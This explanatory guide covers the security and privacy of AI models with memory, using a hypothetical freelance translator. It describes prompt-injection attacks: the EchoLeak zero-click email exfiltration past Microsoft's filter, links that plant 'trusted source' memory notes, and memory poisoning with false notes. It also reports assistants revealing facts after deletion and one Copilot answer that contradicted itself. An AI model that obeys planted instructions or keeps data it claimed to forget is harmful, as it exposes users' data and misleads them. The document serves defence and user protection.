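Even a low failure rate leaves a real risk, because emails cost almost nothing to send. If someone sent 15 hostile emails to each of 10,000 people whose assistants had a 2.3% failure rate, about 230 of the 10,000 attacks would succeed. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported. So it makes sense to set up an assistant on the assumption that an attack will occasionally succeed.

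### EchoLeak, a flaw in reading

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. Researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could use one email to extract any data in Copilot's context, without the recipient clicking on anything, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The attack got past several protections in turn. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that one was a Microsoft filter built to detect planted instructions.

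Aim Labs reported the flaw, EchoLeak, to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers that May, so users didn't have to install anything. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, but The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reported no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously.

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, counts EchoLeak as an example of what he calls the "lethal trifecta": a system has access to private data, reads text from untrusted people, and can send data out. Removing any one of these prevents this kind of theft. A mailbox contains both private data and text from untrusted people, so once Ana has connected hers, she can only restrict the system's ability to send data out.

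Scoped access limits the harm to what the assistant can read and do in that session. If it can open only the contracts folder, an attack can't reach the medical letter. A hostile email may cause harm again if a later search retrieves it, but deleting the email or revoking the permission prevents this. Neither step recovers data the assistant has already sent.

### Planted notes

Memory allows an attack to last beyond one session, because a false statement that the assistant saves from an email can remain after the email is deleted and the mailbox is disconnected. The attack also doesn't have to do anything suspicious at first, because a planted record can go unnoticed until a related question brings it up, as Luo and colleagues describe.

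Microsoft (2026) examined links in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different attempts of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including finance, health and law. The links, typically behind a button offering an AI summary of a page, opened the reader's assistant with a request already filled in. The request asked the assistant to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses promoting themselves, and one sold security products.

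The links could bias the assistant's later recommendations, but they did not put the user's files at risk. In one of Microsoft's imagined cases, a freelancer asks which invoicing tools other freelancers recommend. Her assistant keeps naming the same service, and she assumes it is the industry standard. Ana could easily ask the same question, and by then she would probably have forgotten the button she clicked weeks before.

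Microsoft counted attempts but doesn't report how many assistants saved the notes. It says the effect varied between products and over time. It has added protections to Copilot, and in several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. But the links targeted several companies' assistants, so no single patch could end the practice the way Microsoft's patch ended EchoLeak.

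The links contained a request to remember something, which a filter can look for, but a false statement on its own gives a filter much less to detect. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested this on Aegis, a memory system from Karunanidhi's own company, with 120 questions about users' past chats. For each question, Karunanidhi added three false notes in ordinary language, such as one giving the wrong number of playlists. The share of correct answers fell from 85% to 30%. The system's filter had caught 83% of planted instructions in a separate test, but it rejected none of the 360 false notes, because it couldn't have done so without already having the right answers to compare them with.

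The false notes made up only 1.2% of the stored text but a fifth of the material the model received for each answer, because Karunanidhi wrote them to match the questions. Someone attacking Ana would have to guess what she will ask, which isn't very hard for questions such as when Keller pays or where to send an invoice.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) likewise finds that existing defences against prompt injection cover planted memories only incompletely.

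### Limiting what the assistant can read and send

The simplest defence is to limit which files the assistant can read, and that limit holds however persuasive the attack is. It also reduces how much text from strangers the assistant reads, but does not eliminate it. Clients write most of the documents in Ana's contracts folder, and documents from outsiders can contain hidden instructions. Barracuda describes a résumé with hidden text designed to make a screening tool give the applicant full marks.

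Narrow requests help in a similar way. The Decoder reports that OpenAI advises users to give an assistant explicit instructions instead of telling it to review their emails and do whatever is needed. A request such as "Find Keller's email about the October deadline" leaves less room for planted instructions to change what the assistant does.

The next defence is to separate reading from sending. Loading a web page counts as sending, as email does, because it passes information to whoever runs the site. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional setting that blocks many of the ways ChatGPT can send information out. It limits browsing to stored copies of web pages and turns off agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks online. On personal accounts, it also blocks live access to outside services and changes to connected apps where these conflict with its protections. Organisations got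 the setting in February 2026, and it began to reach personal accounts in June.

Willison (2026) welcomed the setting, and it is sound because it doesn't rely on the model to recognise an attack. However, some of the features Ana wants may stop working, possibly including a live connection to her mailbox. OpenAI considers the setting unnecessary for most users and doesn't guarantee that it stops every leak. The setting also leaves memory unchanged, so the assistant could still save a false note even when no data can get out.

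A system can ask the user to confirm the actions it is still able to take. OpenAI's Safe Url check is meant to detect when ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. It then either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for approval. OpenAI writes that most attacks it knows of fail before this check because the model refuses to comply, but it gives no figures for how many the check stops.

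A confirmation request works better when it tells the user exactly what will happen. Ana will probably approve "Send one file?" without thinking, but she would stop at "Send the Keller contract to an address you have never written to?" Barracuda recommends human approval for payments and changes to suppliers' details, which are rare enough that people may still read the request. Confirmation can't help when the attack only puts a false sentence in a summary, because there is no action to approve.

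### Recording the origin of notes

If the system records whether Ana typed a statement or the assistant read it in an email, it can give her own statements more weight. Aegis does this when it ranks notes for retrieval. Leaving out some smaller terms, its score for a note $m$ and a request $q$ is

$$\text{score}(m) = w_s \cdot \text{sim}(q, m) + w_t \cdot \tau(m)$$

Here $\text{sim}$ is the similarity between the note and the request, and $\tau$ is the trust in the note's origin. It is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for outside sources. The weights $w_s$ and $w_t$ determine how much each part counts. An outside note ranks above one of the user's own if its advantage in similarity is greater than

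$$\frac{0.7 \times w_t}{w_s}$$

With Aegis's default weights, 0.60 for similarity and 0.15 for trust, the threshold is 0.175. The false notes had a similarity advantage of 0.32 because their wording matched the questions, so the defence had almost no effect and accuracy was 32%. Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.45 and 0.35, which raised the threshold to 0.544 and accuracy to 47.5%, still far below the original 85%.

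In a test with no false notes, where the right answers were in text from outside sources, the stronger setting cut accuracy from 86% to 4%. Ana's assistant would ignore a new deadline because it came from Keller's email. But the system nearly always replied that it didn't know. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of retrieved notes that can come from outside, instead of lowering their scores, but hasn't tested the idea.

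The label also has to stay attached when the assistant rewrites the text. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) points out that when an assistant summarises a web page, the resulting note looks like one of its own, and the system may lose track of the source. It proposes permanently recording the note's origin when the system writes it, so that no later summary can make it look more trustworthy. *MemLineage* (2026) describes a system that signs every note and records which earlier material it came from. This adds less than a millisecond per operation, so speed is no reason to leave it out. But even a perfect record only shows where a statement came from, and a statement from a trusted client can still be wrong.

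### Noticing and reviewing new notes

If the assistant shows a notice when it writes a note, the user can reject the note while she still remembers what she was doing. "Saved from an email: Keller's payment term is now 90 days" would make Ana check the change. Claude shows a notice for sensitive notes, but a payment term doesn't count as sensitive. ChatGPT writes notes in a background process, when she may not be looking. Notices could also become so frequent that she ignores them, so a sensible compromise would be to show one whenever a note comes from text the user didn't write.

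Periodic review catches some of what the other defences miss. Microsoft advises users to review their assistant's stored memories, delete any they don't recognise, and consider clearing the memory after clicking a questionable link. If a planted note affects 20% of 30 chats a week, as assumed earlier, it influences six answers a week. If Ana reviews her notes every four weeks, the planted note will last two weeks on average and affect 12 answers. With a weekly review, it would affect three.

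This assumes she recognises the note as false. A note that she "trusts one invoicing service above all others" is easy to spot, but a wrong payment term looks like any other fact about a client. She should check notes about money against the contract, and preferably not let the assistant keep such notes.

### Permissions for Ana's mailbox

| Permission | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the contracts folder | Grant | It answers most of her questions about clients and contains little text from strangers |
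| Read the calendar | Grant | It holds her deadlines, though she should stop it from adding strangers' invitations automatically |
| Read the whole mailbox | Refuse as a lasting permission | It combines the medical letter with text from anyone who writes to her |
| Send mail | Refuse | A successful attack could send her files to anyone |
| Change or delete mail | Refuse | An attack could remove the evidence, and she rarely needs this help |
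| Save notes from mail | Refuse, by turning memory off | A false statement could outlast the email it came from |

If Ana needs help with one email from Keller, she can paste it into a chat, so the assistant reads one person's text instead of 20,000 emails. For a larger job, such as finding every message about late payments, she can turn off memory and web access, connect the mailbox with read-only access, and disconnect it when the job is done.

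She loses little by refusing the assistant permission to send email. It can write a reply in the chat, and she can copy it into her mail program after checking the text and the address. Some services combine drafting and sending in a single permission, and she should refuse that one too.

Even with these settings, a planted email can distort a summary. If the assistant reports that a supplier has new bank details, Ana should open the original email and then ring the supplier on a number she already had.

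## Correcting, deleting and transferring what the assistant holds

Ana's contract with Keller has ended, and it requires her to delete his documents and rates. If she types "Forget everything about Keller" into a chat, his details may remain in several places that the request doesn't reach.

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives examples of commercial assistants failing to forget facts. Right after a user asked ChatGPT to forget a fact, it mentioned the fact again. Copilot removed a fact from its saved memories and replied that it wouldn't keep it, but later referred to the fact because it was still in the chat.

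In a larger test, Ohrimenko gave GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, ten facts about each of 100 invented people and then asked it to forget one fact about each. With the conversation still in its input, the model correctly answered 98.5% of the questions about the facts it was meant to forget, down from 100% before the request. On another set of facts, its accuracy rose from 89% to 95% after the request, possibly because the request repeated the fact. If Ana types "Forget that Keller pays €0.12 a word", she only adds another copy of his rate to the conversation.

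### What forgetting requires for each method

If the assistant has only read Keller's contract in its folder, Ana can revoke its permission or move the contract elsewhere, but any clause the assistant quoted stays in the chat. According to OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat also deletes the app data kept in it, while archiving the chat keeps both. Ana can correct a fact simply by editing the file, and the next search can find the new version.

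With a note, she has to delete both the note and the chat it came from. Other messages can still give the fact away. Suppose she once told ChatGPT what Keller pays per word, and it replied that his 9,400 words came to €1,128. If she removed only her own message, anyone could recover the rate from the reply:

$$\frac{1{,}128}{9{,}400} = 0.12$$

Ohrimenko therefore defines deletion by tracing which earlier messages the model had in its input when it wrote each reply. Deleting a message $m$ means removing the whole set

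$$\text{Dep}(m) = \{m\} \cup \bigcup_{m' :\, m \in \text{context}(m')} \text{Dep}(m')$$

where $\text{context}(m')$ contains the messages that the model received before writing $m'$. The set includes every reply written with $m$ in the input, every reply written with one of those replies in the input, and so on. This is strict, since the model may have received Keller's rate without using it. If the whole conversation goes into every input, deleting the first message means deleting all the replies.

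Ohrimenko's own system, DeLLM, avoids this by giving the model only the most relevant earlier messages and recording which ones it used. After the deletion requests, models using DeLLM answered only 2.5% of the questions about the forgotten facts and still answered all those about the other facts. A simpler system deleted every message whose embedding was close to that of the forgotten fact. To remove as much as DeLLM did, it had to delete so many messages that accuracy on the remaining facts fell from 100% to about 26%. DeLLM can still miss links between the user's messages, for example if one mentions her city and another the river she runs beside.

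The provider can't delete a single line about Keller from a per-user adapter. It has to discard the adapter or train a new one on Ana's emails without his. Going by Salemi and Zamani's experiments, retraining takes about 16 minutes of processor time, which is manageable for one user. But the provider can retrain only if it has kept her other emails or can collect them again, and keeping them is a privacy risk. Discarding the adapter without retraining avoids that risk but loses everything else the adapter had learned about her style.

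Removing data from a model shared by millions of people is much harder. To remove it exactly, the developer must retrain all or part of the model without it, which is expensive. Cheaper methods adjust the existing weights to approximate that result, but Ohrimenko cites research showing that people may still be able to extract the data. Ana should therefore decide whether to allow training on her chats before she discusses a client in them, because changing the setting later doesn't undo past training.

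For most users, an assistant's stored notes are a more immediate problem than its weights, but *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of assistants with memory, finds that research on forgetting deals almost entirely with weights and rarely with tracing a fact through those notes.

### Forgetting Keller in ChatGPT

Ana's contract requires a full deletion because a corrected note, such as "Keller is a former client", would still contain his name. A correction would be enough if she only wanted ChatGPT to stop treating Keller as a current client.

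Before she deletes anything, she should save her invoices outside ChatGPT, because she will need them for her taxes and can't restore a deleted chat. OpenAI lists the places she needs to delete data from. It makes sense to delete the notes last, since ChatGPT can write new ones from any chats that are still there.

| Place | What Ana does | Why this step isn't enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Connected apps | Moves Keller's folder out of the Drive account that ChatGPT can read, or disconnects Drive | Earlier chats keep what ChatGPT read |
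| Library files | Deletes the contract and glossary she uploaded | The chats may quote them |
| Chats, including archived ones | Deletes every chat about Keller | Saved memories and Library files are separate |
| Saved memories | Deletes each entry about him | The original chat may still contain the fact |
| Memory summary | Deletes anything about him that is left | The summary doesn't show everything |

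The chats will probably take longest. Ana can't delete a single message from ChatGPT, so if a conversation covers both Keller's late payment and a soup recipe, she has to delete all of it. Searching for his name will miss any chat where he appears only as "the client in Berlin". She should also check her custom instructions and the files in her projects, which remain until she deletes them or the project.

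Selecting "Don't mention this again" or turning memory off would be easier, but neither would delete the chats about him. If she turned memory back on, ChatGPT could write new notes from those chats.

Deleted chats disappear from Ana's account at once. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company then schedules them for permanent deletion within 30 days. It makes exceptions for chats it must keep for legal or security reasons, and for chats it has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account. It may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, for safety and debugging. If Ana finishes deleting on 1 December, most of the data should be gone by 31 December.

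### Checking that the fact is gone

Jarin and colleagues tested deletion in June and July 2026. They gave five assistants unusual details about two invented people, then deleted the chats and memories, waited 48 hours and asked about each detail. The table shows how often the assistants, when asked directly, revealed a detail that the user had mentioned but had not asked them to remember.

| Assistant | After deleting only the chats | After deleting chats and memory |
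|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% |

Replika, a companion app, still revealed details in 13.4% of its answers after full deletion.

The results for ChatGPT and Copilot look bad, but some of the details may have disappeared later, since 48 hours is far less than the 30 days OpenAI allows itself. The unusual details made lucky guesses less likely, although a model can easily guess someone's gender. The results also varied a lot, and Copilot revealed only 1.9% after deletion when the users had pasted in text containing phrases such as "remember this".

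Ana should test ChatGPT once when she finishes and again after 30 days. A temporary chat with personalisation on works well for this because it can use existing memories but doesn't create new ones. In an ordinary chat, her question would put Keller's name back into her history.

She should ask about something specific and unusual, such as the title of the last manual she translated for him. Asking about his rate is a poor test because a model might guess it. A general question such as "What do you remember about me?" is also weak, since Jarin and colleagues found that specific questions brought up many details that general ones missed.

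She should then set a task in which his name might come up without her mentioning it, such as "List the clients I should send a New Year's card." In one case in the audit, Copilot responded that it had no birth date for a user, then gave the date in response to a different kind of prompt. If Keller comes up, the sources listed under the answer may lead her to a chat or file she missed. If he doesn't, his details are probably no longer reaching the model, but this doesn't show whether OpenAI has erased every copy.

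### Notes that outlive their chats

When a user deletes a chat, the notes in the current version of Claude's memory remain, and the user has to delete them separately. In the older version, which Anthropic says a small number of organisations still use, the chat's content dropped out of the memory summary within 24 hours.

The older design made information easier to remove, because deleting the chats about Keller also removed him from the summary. But a user who cleared out old chats could lose notes she wanted. If Ana had mentioned short emails in only one conversation, deleting that conversation would have removed the preference too. The current design keeps the preference and lets her edit it, but she could delete every chat about Keller and reasonably think she had removed him, when he would still be in the summary.

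When a user deletes a chat, an assistant could avoid both problems by listing the notes that came from it and asking which ones to keep. Ohrimenko suggests a similar step, in which the system shows all the messages it is about to remove and explains why. Either step would require the system to record where each note came from.

In August 2026, according to Anthropic, turning memory off for a whole organisation permanently deleted everyone's notes. Under the later rules, the notes remain, but members can't view or delete them while memory is off. A translation agency that wants the notes deleted should therefore ask its staff to reset their memory before turning memory off.

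### How people think memory works

Users can delete notes separately only if they know the notes are separate. For *Understanding Users’ Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM’s RAG-based Memory* (2025), Zhang, Ma and colleagues interviewed 18 people in China about how they thought memory worked, using ChatGPT as the main example.

Some participants thought memory lasted only for one conversation. Others thought their chats became part of the model's training data. A third group, many of whom had technical experience, thought the system processed their chats, for example by picking out or summarising important points. This last view is closest to how stored notes work. Many participants admitted they didn't know, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

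These beliefs affect whether people delete what the assistant holds. Someone who thinks memory ends with the conversation has no reason to look for saved notes. Someone may also see no point in deleting her chats if she thinks the model has already learned from them. One participant had turned memory on but never opened the page for managing it. Another doubted that deleting a memory in the app also removed it from the company's database, and Jarin and colleagues' results give that doubt some support.

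The participants were between 19 and 27 and mostly students, so the study can't show how common each belief is. But if well-educated young users misunderstand memory, a company shouldn't expect its other customers to realize that the assistant can keep notes from a deleted chat. The delete button is a good place to explain this.

The participants wanted to see what the system had inferred, which notes it was using and which old note a new one had replaced. One suggested timed deletion, which would have let Ana set Keller's details to be deleted when his contract ended.

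In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 179 cases from 146 American users who had wanted an AI to forget something, and sorted them into 15 categories. Some categories, such as emotionally vulnerable experiences, are not on the usual lists of sensitive data. Existing controls suit these cases badly. Turning memory off also stops the assistant from using helpful notes, and deleting notes one by one requires the user to find them. A temporary chat works only if the user chooses it before typing.

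Xu and colleagues therefore built FENCE, which lets a user choose categories once and then keeps conversations that involve them out of memory. The model can still use the information for the current task. In a small test, 15 participants found FENCE easier to use and more trustworthy than deleting notes afterwards. Blocking a whole conversation also loses any harmless facts in it, but a standing rule against saving clients' details would have spared Ana much of this work.

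### Rights under EU law

In the EU, Ana also has legal rights that don't depend on the controls in the app. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, she can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about her and have mistakes corrected. She can have data erased in certain circumstances, for example if the company no longer needs it or she withdraws the consent the company relied on. The company may still keep data that the law requires it to keep. It normally has a month to respond.

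These rights also cover notes that the assistant has inferred, because the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person. If ChatGPT had concluded from the dialysis leaflet that Ana was a kidney patient, she could ask for a copy of that note and have it corrected or erased. A formal request may also reveal notes that the app doesn't display. Across the five assistants that Jarin and colleagues tested, specific questions revealed about 21 percentage points more of the details than the memory pages did.

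The right to data portability is narrower. It lets Ana receive the data she has provided to a service, in a common, machine-readable format, so that she can take it to another. Under 2017 guidelines from EU data protection authorities, this covers data the service records as she uses it, but not what the service infers about her. She can therefore demand her chats in this format, but probably not the profile an assistant has inferred from them.

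Keller has rights over the notes about him too, although he would first have to find out that they exist.

It is less clear how these rights apply to trained weights. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous and that regulators must judge each case. It added that regulators could order a company to delete a model if the training was unlawful. Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, wrote in draft guidance quoted by Jarin and colleagues that correction or erasure "may not be possible without retraining the model" or deleting it. An adapter trained only on Ana's emails would be hard to call anonymous, so she would have a good case for having it deleted.

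Jarin and colleagues recommend that regulators apply existing rights of access and deletion to an assistant's memory. They also want providers to ensure that deleted information can't appear in later answers or actions. This is a better standard than just removing an entry from a list, since users mostly care whether the assistant will bring the fact up again.

The features available to a user can also depend on where she lives. As of July 2026, Google's *Personal Intelligence* listed the feature as unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria, without giving a reason.

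### Moving to another assistant

In March 2026 Google introduced a tool for bringing memories from other assistants into Gemini. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) explains that the user copies a prompt from Gemini into her old assistant, then pastes the resulting summary of her memories into Gemini. Anthropic also offers memory import and export, which it describes as experimental.

Short statements transfer well between assistants, because "Prefers short emails" means much the same to any model. Ana would have to connect her calendar again, since permissions don't transfer. A summary may leave out when and where the old assistant learned each fact, and which project it belonged to. An adapter can't be moved to a different model because its matrices fit the weights of the model it was trained for.

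The old assistant may omit notes when it writes the summary. When Jarin and colleagues asked ChatGPT what it remembered about a user, it mentioned 26 of the 83 details they were testing, but all their checks together found that it had stored 67. If an export worked equally badly, it would carry over

$$\frac{26}{67} \approx 39\%$$

of the stored details. Google's prompt may do better, since its purpose is to draw out the whole memory. But notes can go missing even when a company moves them between its own systems. After switching users to the new version of Claude's memory, Anthropic let them export the old one until 9 September 2026 and paste back anything Claude seemed to have forgotten.

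Mistakes can move along with the correct notes. Gaertner objects that such a summary consists more of what a system inferred the user meant than of what she said. If ChatGPT has saved "Prefers brief answers", Gemini will receive the note without the conversation about emails that would show it is wrong. Ana should therefore edit the text before she pastes it. She has to delete the notes in ChatGPT separately, along with the chat that now contains a summary of her whole profile.

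The more an assistant has stored about its user, the more work it takes to switch to another. If Ana had 60 notes and only 39% of them transferred, she would have to restate about 37, after working out which were missing. She might stay with ChatGPT for that reason even if a rival translated better. Import tools reduce this work, and companies have good reason to build them because they bring in customers. Companies have less reason to make exports complete, and EU law probably doesn't require exports to include what a company has inferred about the user.

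Ana can depend less on any one company by keeping her own page of instructions that covers her email style, her allergy and the file formats she uses. She can paste it into the custom instructions of whichever assistant she chooses. The page won't include habits she has never noticed, but she can read and correct every line, and she can keep it when she switches assistants.
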